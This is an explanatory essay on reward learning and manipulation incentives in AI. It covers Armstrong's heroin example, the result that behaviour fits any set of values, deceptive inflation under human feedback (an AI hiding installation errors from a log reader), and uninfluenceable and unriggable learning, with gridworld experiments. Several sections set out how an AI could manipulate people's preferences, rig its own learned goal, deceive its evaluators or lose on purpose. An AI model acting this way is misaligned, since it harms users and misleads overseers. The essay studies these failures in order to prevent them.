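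### How fixed values can still lead to manipulation

Under the AI's model, it manipulates nobody, because the same compound function describes her before and after it acts. The AI only chooses which half of the function applies. Armstrong argues that the AI has the wrong μ. In reality, forced heroin overwrites what she wanted. Anyone would crave more of it afterwards, so her craving is no evidence about her values. On this view, the AI has replaced her preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

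The defences discussed so far don't prevent this. Dewey's result stops an agent from deliberately raising the probability of a favourite utility function, but this AI has already settled on one, so it has no reason to do that. Cutting the influence path doesn't help either, because the AI's model contains no path from its actions to her values.

If the AI had correctly assumed that heroin overwrites people's values, it would have left her alone. Armstrong doesn't do this calculation, but suppose the AI had spread its remaining 10% evenly over the other 23 functions. It would then learn only from her sober behaviour, which leaves the five functions on which she dislikes heroin when left alone. The simple "dislikes heroin" function would have about 96% of the probability. Forcing heroin on her would score about −0.95, and leaving her alone would score 1.

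Armstrong's claim that the AI cannot learn the right μ by observation holds for an AI that is certain people are rational, but an AI that initially gave some probability to both the rationality and overwriting assumptions would do better. Only a compound function with a prior of about 0.4% explains her behaviour on the rationality assumption, while functions with a combined prior of about 47% explain it on the overwriting assumption. Her behaviour therefore favours overwriting by about 107 to 1, and the AI would force the drug only if it initially gave overwriting a probability below about 0.5%.

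But that advantage comes from the prior, which favoured simple functions and included a hint about heroin. A commenter on the post suggested replacing the drug with a single sock and the craving with a wish for another sock. This version has the same structure, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Most people would say being given the sock showed her what she liked. Without the hint, the AI could conclude the same about heroin and attribute her sober reluctance to ignorance, because she had never tried it.

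### An objection about an added constant

Another commenter argued that the AI's choice in the model is undefined. Subtracting 1,000 from the half of the compound function that applies when the AI forces the drug would not change the person's behaviour. She chooses only how to react, not whether the AI drugs her, and all five reactions lose the same 1,000, so she still craves heroin. But forcing the drug now scores −998, while leaving her alone still scores 1, so an AI that learned this version would never force the drug. Subtracting only 1.5 would be enough to reverse its choice. The AI cannot tell from her behaviour which version is right, so what it does depends on its prior.

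Armstrong's 25 functions include no shifted versions because he ties each score to the strength of her reaction. He explained that he had first set the model up with reward signals, and took strong drug-seeking as evidence that utility was higher with the drug. The commenter asked why it wasn't evidence that utility was very low without the drug. Armstrong agreed that this was a good point. Other readers had supported it with the example of a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. An addict would seek this drug desperately and be worse off than if she had never taken it.

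On the constant, Armstrong replied that designers should normalize utility functions, or put them on a common scale, before an AI compares them. He asked whether the same procedure could compare the two halves of a compound function. The commenter thought the natural way to compare them was to watch what the person tries to bring about. Suppose the AI always causes some event X when it gives the drug, and the person can influence X. If she tries to make X happen, the half of her utility function that corresponds to X is better for her, and if she tries to prevent X, that half is worse. If she does neither, the AI should treat the halves as equal and gain nothing by causing X.

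This limits what the heroin model can show, because the bad result depends on the person having no choice until after the injection. If she could resist, even an AI that assumed she was perfectly rational would learn that she preferred to be left alone. However, the commenter's rule gives little protection against influence that people don't notice. A user who doesn't realize that her assistant is changing her tastes won't resist, so the AI would count the change as neutral and could make it for some other reason.

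The difficulty with the constant is an instance of a general result. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even expert behaviour that fits the assumed form of rationality determines a reward function only up to a "potential", an amount attached to each state of the world. A potential usually does no harm, because it shifts the total reward of every plan starting from a given state by the same constant, which leaves the best plan unchanged. But an AI that decides whether someone starts out drugged or sober is choosing between two states, and the unknown amounts attached to them can determine which one it chooses.

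Armstrong and the commenter also disagreed about where the AI would stop. Armstrong saw heroin as a first step towards wireheading her completely. Once she was addicted, the AI could offer her heroin for agreeing that a utility function r was her true one, and she would agree to any r. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail, again because r and r − 1,000 look the same from outside. The commenter added that the AI might addict people even when this made them harder to satisfy, for example if they then wanted twice as much heroin as it could supply.

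### Why behaviour fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner therefore contains all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

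Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. They assume that the AI already knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching her for longer would not resolve the ambiguity.

For example, suppose the dinner assistant's user orders salad every time she chooses between salad, a burger and noodle soup. In the earlier table, these scored 8, 0 and 6 for health and 2, 10 and 7 for taste.

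| How she chooses | What she values | What she orders | What the AI serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best dinner | Health | Salad | Salad |
| Picks the worst dinner | Health with its sign reversed (−8, 0, −6) | Salad | Burger |
| Orders salad whatever she values | Taste | Salad | Burger |
| Orders salad whatever she values | Nothing | Salad | Anything |
| Picks the best dinner | Doing whatever she in fact does | Salad | Salad |

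All five rows predict her order perfectly. In the second row, the AI concludes that she hates healthy food but is very bad at avoiding it, so it serves her a burger to help her.

Regret is the gap between the best score available under a reward function and the score the AI achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, without further assumptions, an AI's regret under some reward function will be at least half the largest regret possible, whatever it does. The AI can still hedge, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes doing so by minimizing the worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the feedback. It criticizes most existing methods for picking one of these functions arbitrarily and acting as if it were true. If the AI considers only the first two rows and uses regret as the loss, its loss could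 be as high as 8 with salad or the burger but at most 6 with soup, so it serves soup. This limits the damage but doesn't help the AI learn whether she likes healthy food.

One could reply that the hypothesis that a person always picks the worst option is bizarre, and that an AI should prefer simpler explanations. The heroin calculation gives some hope for this approach, since a preference for simple utility functions favoured the right assumption there. Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

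Any correct explanation yields the person's policy when its planner is applied to its reward function, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The explanation "she does what she does and values nothing" is close to this minimum because it consists of the policy and a few extra symbols. The explanation that she values doing whatever she does is about as short. An explanation that people would find reasonable, with real desires and real biases, has to contain much more. The heroin calculation compared only two assumptions and left out these short but useless explanations.

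Reversing the sign is also cheap. Define the planner −p as the one that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so the reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its description is longer or shorter by at most a small amount. This need not be a disaster in practice. A common form of simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the two minus signs cost ten bits, the reversed pair gets about a thousandth of the weight of the original, which would hardly affect an average over the two. The explanations in which she values nothing, or values whatever she does, are a bigger obstacle, because they can be far shorter than the reasonable one.

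Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these degenerate explanations are simple, provided that the programming language isn't rigged (for example, by letting a single character stand for the true explanation). They only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is complex, arguing that human biases have a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get such differences right. People also disagree about what is rational. Researchers have found differences between cultures, and some participants changed their minds about an economic puzzle after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but these examples don't measure how long the reasonable explanation is.

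People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. An AI would need some of these too. Despite the theorem, inferring preferences can be useful without a complete theory of them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and report a 16–24% improvement in route quality. We can reasonably assume that travellers are fairly good at choosing routes they like. Rawat and Rust also say that many reward functions can explain the same choices, and that the whole field still assumes people maximize expected reward given their beliefs.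 That assumption is least safe for someone the AI has just drugged or persuaded.

### Overriding a person's values

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper puts the drug case in terms of planners. The AI can leave the person alone or override her so that she perfectly pursues any reward function it picks. If it overrides her, two explanations fit everything she does. One is that her values always included this new goal, on the condition that the AI overrode her. The other is that her values haven't changed but she can no longer act on them.

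Overriding can pay even if the AI thinks the first explanation very unlikely. Suppose that she would score 10 by her ordinary values if left alone. The AI finds a goal that is very easy to satisfy, worth 100 if it really was hers, and making her pursue it would leave her at 9.5 by her ordinary values. With only a 1% chance that the goal was hers, overriding scores

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4

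which beats 10. If she isn't fully rational, the AI can gain even when it is certain of her ordinary values, by overriding her so that she pursues those values perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores poorly on that function. This covers forced heroin, but because the definition has no natural default, an AI that merely fails to make her perfectly rational also, oddly, counts as overriding her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are arguably what most people would object to losing.

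### Modelling what the person believes

People's values are harder to infer because people can be wrong about the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A player holds a full house that loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he does. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and she acts rationally in both cases. An AI could infer what she wants if it could tell what she believes about his cards.

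*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people compare outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The standard theory assumes that the people see everything the AI does. The paper examines what happens if they see only part of it.

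In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI installs two pieces of software and a person reads the log. The second installation fails. If the AI leaves the error message visible, she rates the result −4. If it adds a command that hides errors, the log looks clean and she rates it +1. Training then rewards the AI for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the AI makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would and scores better in training as a result. They also describe overjustification, where an AI does worse work because it puts effort into reducing people's underestimates of that work. Their example is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much she did last week, leaving no time to plan the next. They proved a result for cases where what people see depends only on what happened, with no randomness. In these cases,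 if standard training produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the evaluators, the trained policy shows at least one of these faults.

Suppose the developers know exactly what the person believes when she sees each log, so they can treat her ratings as judgments of what she thought had happened. Several reward functions may still fit those ratings. For example, a log shows a successful installation, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI used the error-hiding command. If her rating is 5, she may value success at 5 whether or not the AI used the command. She may also value it at 0 without the command and 50 with it, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5. An AI that learned the second reward function would take extra steps to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of changes to the values of outcomes that leave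 her expected value unchanged under every belief she forms.

They tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four versions of the software task. The ordinary method failed in all four. The method with the correct belief model found the best action in three, but in the other it still hid errors because some ambiguity remained. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

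It is unrealistic to expect a person to have a probability for every sequence of events that could lie behind a log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The true value of some behaviour, and the rating a person gives it, are then

True value = Σ (actual strength of feature) × R(feature)

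Rating = Σ (strength she believes it has) × R(feature)

R is how much she likes each feature, and is the same in both lines. A human belief model has four parts: the set of features, their actual strength in each piece of behaviour, the strength she believes they have in what she sees, and any limits on what R could be. If a robot hand is only in front of the ball, but she praises it because she thinks it is holding the ball, the developers can credit her praise to grasping.

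In one example, developers want to write stories for a child. They know that children care about four features and how strongly the child thinks each feature is present in each of four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

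The four ratings give four equations with four unknowns. Story 2's rating implies that the values of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons add up to 1, and story 4's implies that three times the first value plus twice the second is 4. Non-linear storytelling is therefore worth 2 and moral lessons are worth −1. The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when, as in this example, the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true value of any behaviour.

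Ambiguity can also arise when a person reviews code written by an AI. Suppose one block works but contains a security flaw she misses, and no other block she sees appears to have one. Her ratings then don't show how she feels about security flaws, so even a reward function that treats them as a bonus fits her ratings perfectly. She rates the first block 1 because she sees only that it works. If she then notices a flaw in another block and rates that block −9, the difference shows that a flaw is worth −10 to her. The developers can now correct her rating of the first block to −9, although she still hasn't noticed its flaw.

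This improves on taking ratings at face value, but it requires the developers to know her beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model of those beliefs is enough, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but call this proposal preliminary. A good model would also have to account for the AI's influence on the evaluator. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that evaluators usually have some idea of the answer before they judge, and may defer too much to a system they think knows more than they do.

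Developers cannot learn both her beliefs and her values from her ratings alone, because the planner argument applies again. For any R that isn't zero everywhere, some set of beliefs produces exactly the ratings she gave. Behaviour has similar limits as evidence about AI systems. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour determines an agent's model of the world, and which actions remain possible when that model is uncertain. Asking people factual questions helps. Someone who rates a burger highly can also say how healthy she thinks it is, although the AI then has to assume she answers honestly.

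### When the AI has changed the values themselves

Both belief models assume that what the person cares about stays the same. Lang and colleagues explicitly assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward function. They also leave out AI systems that influence what people observe by telling them things, such as a financial assistant that falsely assures its owner that her savings are growing.

In the dinner assistant example, health and taste are two features with the strengths given earlier. At first the user cares only about health, so she rates each dinner by its health score. After the assistant's sales talk, she rates each one by its taste score.

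Perhaps the talk misled her about the facts, and she now thinks the burger is the healthiest of the three. In that case a model of her beliefs solves the problem, because the assistant can infer that she praises the burger because she values health, and it serves salad. But perhaps she knows exactly how healthy a burger is and has stopped caring about health. Her ratings are the same, but there is no false belief to correct. If the assistant uses only her latest ratings, it concludes that she values taste. Similarly, a person addicted to heroin may know perfectly well what she is asking for.

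Factual questions can distinguish these cases by showing whether the talk changed more than her beliefs, but they don't recover what she valued before it. The model's fixed R also gives the assistant no way to represent a change in her values. If the assistant pools all her ratings, the best-fitting R puts a weight of one half on health and one half on taste, the same as its original prior, so it serves soup. This is again a mixture of values that she never held, and here the weights depend on how many ratings the assistant collected before and after the talk.

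The designers could add a feature that records whether she has heard the talk. The assistant could then fit all her ratings by concluding that she values health if she hasn't heard it and taste if she has. For a new user of the same kind, silence and a salad would be worth 8, and the talk and a burger would be worth 10, so the assistant would give the talk. The extra feature recreates the compound function from the heroin model. The constant is a problem here too, because comparing 8 with 10 assumes that she uses the same scale before and after the talk.

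Another option is to let the person's reward function change over time. Lang and colleagues mention work in which an evaluator's choices depend on a hidden state that changes, as a mood does. An assistant with such a model could correctly conclude that she valued health until it spoke to her and taste afterwards, but its designers would still have to decide which value it should serve.

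## A child choosing a career by asking a parent

Whichever value the designers choose, they won't want the assistant to undo that choice by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) expresses this requirement as two mathematical conditions. "Online" here means that the AI learns its goal while pursuing it, so it can gain by influencing what people tell it.

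The running example is a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and adopts that parent's answer. Success is easier in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 after adopting the banker reward function but only 1 after adopting the doctor reward function. The child stands for the AI, and the parents for the people it learns from.

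### A wide definition of learning

A history h is the full record of what the AI did and observed. The child has four possible histories, because there are two parents and two possible answers. A learning process is any rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, given a complete history h. The child's rule assigns probability 1 to the banker reward function R_B if the answer was "banker", and to the doctor reward function R_D if it was "doctor".

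To score a plan π, the AI considers each history the plan could lead to, works out what it would learn from that history, and scores the history by what it learned:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R(h) ]

The outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum over reward functions.

This definition of learning is deliberately broad, and even covers an AI that writes "banker" on a piece of paper and then adopts whatever is written there. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the paper, shows that it can be hard to tell a good rule from a bad one by its description. In its version of the cake-or-death problem, where death is again easier to supply, the AI can consult two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth.

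Suppose the AI's rule is to work out which guard is honest and adopt that guard's answer once it is certain. If the AI is almost certain that the red guard is honest and would say "cake", it gains by never becoming certain. It could also use the delay to force the guard to say "death". Asking a random guard immediately and adopting his answer gives the wrong goal half the time, but the post counts this as proper learning because the AI learns something from the answer that it cannot choose. If the guard says "cake", either he is honest and people prefer cake, or he is lying and they prefer death. The paper's two conditions likewise concern how an AI learns and do not ensure that it learns the right thing.

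### Uninfluenceable and unriggable

An environment μ specifies how the world would respond to anything the AI might do. In the career example, an environment consists of the answers the two parents would give. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. The child starts with a prior over these environments.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to finding out which environment the AI is in. There must be a fixed table that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, and the process must agree with that table after every history:

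P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The AI's actions may affect how much it finds out about μ, but they change neither μ nor the table.

A process is unriggable if the AI cannot shift its average result. After each history, the process yields a weighted average of reward functions. The condition is that the expression

Σ P(h | π) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R ]

must come out the same for every plan π, both at the start and after anything the AI might already have seen. This looks almost like the formula for V(π), but it averages the reward functions themselves, while V(π) averages the scores they give to what happens.

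Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the AI cannot deliberately push its beliefs about a fixed fact in one direction, as in Dewey's result, and the table turns those beliefs into reward functions in a fixed way. A commenter on a related post, *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, compared an uninfluenceable process to a treatment that has no effect on anyone, and an unriggable process to one whose effects average out to zero.

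### One rule under three priors

The child's rule is the same in every row of this table, and only the prior changes. If a parent says "banker" with probability p, asking that parent is worth 10p + (1 − p).

| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB and DD have probability 1/2 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
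| Their answers are independent and even: each environment has probability 1/4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor": BD is certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

In the first row, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world that the child can learn by asking either parent. The rule's table is simple, with banker for BB and doctor for DD.

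In the second row, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the average result is half R_B and half R_D whichever parent the child asks. But no table of probabilities fits the rule. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child is certain to become a banker. The environment could still be BB or BD, so the table must give banker a probability of 1 in both. Similarly, if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the environment could be BD or DD, so the table must give doctor a probability of 1 in both. These requirements contradict each other for BD. If the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career, although the child doesn't know in advance which career it will be.

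In the third row, the child knows that asking the mother leads to banking and asking the father leads to medicine, so the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues say this isn't really learning.

The difference between asking the mother and asking the father can be calculated for any prior. The mother says "banker" in BB and BD, and the father says it in BB and DB, so asking the mother is worth

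9 × [ P(BD) − P(DB) ]

more than asking the father. The rule is unriggable exactly when BD and DB are equally likely, as the follow-up post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains. A child who is sure that the parents disagree, but has no idea which of them favours banking, is therefore still in the unriggable case.

The same post argues that this balance is fragile. Suppose the parents' answers start out independent and even, and then the child finds the mother's diary, which makes it 80% likely that she will say "banker". BD now has a probability of 0.4 and DB a probability of 0.1, so asking the mother is worth 2.7 more. (Strictly, if the child could have found a diary, the rule was riggable from the start, because the condition has to hold after anything the child might see.)

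An uninfluenceable process doesn't have this weakness. In the post's example, a ghost with a firm opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks and answers through them. The child hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as before. But if the child finds the ghost's diary, its expectations of both parents change equally, so it still gains nothing by choosing between them. The same is true if the parents agreed on an answer beforehand.

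### Losing at chess on purpose

An AI can manipulate an unriggable process even if it has no diary to read. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour and its reward function. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may invert its reward function, which swaps the two reward functions but not the colours.

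The agent has a 50% chance of each reward function whether or not it inverts, so the process is unriggable. But if it inverts, it will play the opposite color to the one whose win it is rewarded for, so it gets the reward by losing. Against an equally strong opponent, and ignoring draws, playing to win earns about 0.5 on average, while playing to lose should earn close to 1, so the agent inverts.

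Inverting keeps the average of the reward functions the same but changes which reward function goes with which colour, and V(π) depends on that pairing. The dinner assistant gained from a yes-man in the same way, by matching the value it suggested to whether the burger bar was open.

### Equivalence through impossible worlds

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove that the two conditions are almost equivalent. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same weighted average of reward functions after every history. The AI also assigns the same probabilities to everything it might observe under both processes, so the same plans are best. The theorem requires a large enough set of possible environments. The set of all deterministic environments, in which a given sequence of actions always produces the same observations, is large enough.

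The original four environments are enough for the child whose parents give independent and even answers, as long as the table is allowed to contain unusual mixtures of the two reward functions.

| Environment | Reward function in the table | Its value here |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 0.5 × R_B + 0.5 × R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 1.5 × R_D − 0.5 × R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their two entries is R_B, worth 10. If she says "doctor", the average is R_D, worth 1. The child behaves as before, but the table is strange because, if both parents favour banking, the true goal now includes a penalty for success as a doctor. Another table works equally well. It gives 2 × R_B for BB, 2 × R_D for DD and nothing when the parents disagree.

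Four environments are no longer enough if the parents write down their answers beforehand and the child sees both notes after choosing a parent. The child then knows which environment it was in. When the notes disagree, the child becomes a banker if it chose one parent and a doctor if it chose the other, so no single career in the table can be right for that environment. The theorem still holds, but only with twelve more environments, in which the child's choice of parent changes what the parents have already written. Armstrong and colleagues call these impossible. The prior gives each of the 16 environments a probability of 1/16, and the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, so the child's predictions are the same as before.

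The theorem also applies to the chess agent. The paper doesn't work out this case, but an equivalent uninfluenceable process is easy to construct. Suppose the colour the agent should want to win is picked at random, with even odds, before the agent acts. If the agent doesn't invert, the coin assigns it that colour, and if it does invert, the coin assigns it the other one. The coin still looks fair, and every history leads to the same reward function as in the original story. The reward function now depends only on the colour picked in advance, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still inverts and loses on purpose.

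Uninfluenceability therefore offers little protection if the AI's prior may include environments that cannot exist. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* suspected that if people can clearly influence the result in reality, a prior that makes the process uninfluenceable may involve some strange assumptions about the world. The commenter tried and failed to find a simple example, but the coin that responds to the agent's choice seems to be one.

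### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can make an AI choose a plan that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother now lowers the child's reward by 1 point under either reward function.

| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
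| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But the child scores asking the mother by R_B and asking the father by R_D, because those are the reward functions it would learn. It therefore compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. It would do so as long as the penalty for asking her was below 9 points. The child ends up with 9 points by the values it has adopted, much as Alice ended up content with her unhealthy diet, but it gave up 1 point to adopt them.

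Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the process is unriggable, the best plan never involves such a sacrifice. The average reward function is then the same whatever the AI does, so a plan that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function is also worse under the average.

A riggable process doesn't always lead to a loss. Without the extra penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if the AI would accept a guaranteed loss under some relabelling of its reward functions. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but replaces the reward functions it leads to, in a way that preserves weighted averages. Their proof uses two actions that lead, on average, to different reward functions. They relabel the first average as a reward function that gives 1 to the first action and 2 to the second,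 and the second average as one that gives −1 to the first action and 0 to the second. The AI scores each action by the reward function that action leads to, so it compares 1 with 0 and takes the first action, although the second is better by 1 under both reward functions. So a designer who has seen no such loss in one task cannot assume that the same rule will be safe in another.

### Using what the AI would have learned

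Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a message in an envelope. If an AI has to maximize the reward function someone wrote there an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If it has to maximize whatever reward function will be there in an hour, it can write the message itself. If its goal is instead the reward function that would have been there in an hour had nobody turned the AI on, it can still write a message, but that won't help it learn what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

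In general, the designers choose a fixed reference policy, π₀. For each environment, they ask which histories this policy would have produced and what the original rule would have learned from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

This fills in the table that an uninfluenceable process needs. The AI can follow any policy, but it scores the results by what it would have learned under π₀. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy for the concert robot applied the same idea to a single event. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats the construction as a special case of its own method.

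If the reference policy is to ask the mother, the table gives banker for BB and BD, and doctor for DB and DD. A child who knows that the mother would say "banker" has no reason to ask her, because it can become a banker without losing the extra point for asking, and score 10.

The method also works for the chess agent if its reference policy is not to invert. If the coin lands heads, the agent's goal should be for white to win, because that is the reward function it would have had without inverting. Inverting no longer changes this goal, so the agent plays to win.

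### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north of the starting square and a stethoscope directly south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall, or after ten turns.

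The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it stays undecided and gives each reward function a weight of one half. The simulation has 36 possible states, each combining one of the twelve squares with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided).

The researchers compared a standard agent, which used this rule directly, with a counterfactual agent whose reference policy was to walk straight to the mother, so that its correct reward function was whatever the mother would say. Both agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and tried a random action 10% of the time. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the average scores of the best plans, treating the mother's answer as correct.

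| Prior | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own rule | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and even | Visits the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree | Visits the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

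In the first row, the standard agent knows in advance what the mother will say. But its rule counts an answer only after the agent has heard it, so it takes four extra turns to visit her. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent's visit is a small case of accepting a certain loss, because going straight to the money is better under both reward functions.

In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking either parent. It knows that both would say "doctor", which would leave it with a reward of at most 1. If it asks neither, half its weight stays on R_B, so it expects a reward of 5 from the money, minus 0.1 for the turn. It therefore goes to the money, which is worth nothing under the reward function that either parent would have given it.

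The rule wasn't riggable in the original career example because both parents say "doctor", so it makes no difference which one the child asks. Here, the option of asking nobody makes it riggable. Armstrong and colleagues cite another example of how a small change can do this, from *Rigging is a form of wireheading*. A forum bot gets a reward for admitting users who know the password. Checking passwords is harmless, and so is asking users for them. But if the bot can also tell users things, it can get more reward by giving them the password while nominally asking for it.

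In the third row, the standard agent visits the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 by its own rule, but scores −0.3 in the half of cases where the mother would have disagreed. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother. In the fourth row, the parents agree, so both agents visit the father and score the same.

The third row depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent's true score would be 5.2, and that of the agent that follows the mother would be only 2.25. The first two rows are stronger evidence against the standard rule, because the standard agent's detour lowers its score by 0.4 points under either reward function, and in the second row both parents would have said the same thing.

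The scores of all these plans can also be worked out by hand. The experiments mainly show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad plans without anyone programming it to manipulate. They are weaker evidence about whether the counterfactual method would work elsewhere, because "what the mother would say" is unusually easy to specify.

### What the designers have to supply

The designers have to choose the reference policy. In the career example, "ask the mother" and "ask the father" both give an uninfluenceable process, but they lead to different careers if the parents disagree, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. If the parents were perfectly manipulable, a reference policy that picked its suggestions at random would give Demski's mixture.

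The designers also need a model of what would have happened under that policy, and observation alone may not provide one. In the chess example, the counterfactual agent plays to win if its model contains an ordinary fair coin. Suppose instead that its model contains the coin that responds to its choices. If the agent inverts and the coin lands heads, then under this model the coin would have landed tails if the agent hadn't inverted. The agent plays white but concludes that it should want black to win, so it loses on purpose again. The two models give the same probabilities for everything the agent could ever see, so the designers have to rule out the strange one themselves.

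This is harder with people than with coins. If the reference policy is silence, an assistant that has talked with someone for years would need to know what she would have said if it had stayed silent, which nobody has observed. If she learned something useful from the assistant and changed her mind for good reasons, the construction discards that change along with any manipulation.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic way to make a process unriggable by adding a correction to each result so that the average stays fixed. The method still needs a reference policy, and the corrected results can be odd. Suppose one action always makes the child a banker, while another decides between banking and medicine by a fair coin flip. If the reference policy is the first action, the corrected average must always be R_B. When the flip gives medicine, the corrected result is half R_B and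 half R_D. When it gives banking, the result is 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D, which penalizes success as a doctor, although nobody proposed such a goal. The correction guarantees only that the process is unriggable, so an AI might still exploit it as the chess agent did.

Both methods require the designers to decide a lot in advance. Even the rule "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the AI can apply to the real world. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, since designers often want to correct a goal after seeing what an AI does with it. The paper leaves open whether there are compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to change later.

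A learning process can meet both conditions and still lead an AI to manipulate people. The commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an AI whose reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles. The learning process assigns this reward function probability 1 after every history, so nothing the AI does can influence the result. The AI still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. The heroin model has the same structure.

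For this reason, the commenter thought that the paper's approach was probably a dead end, though uninfluenceability was still a useful property for an AI to have. Uninfluenceability prevents the AI from choosing its reward function but doesn't limit what that function can take into account. The commenter suggested modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, so that designers could specify which effects on the teacher the AI should have no incentive to cause.

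## Ignoring effects that run through people's preferences

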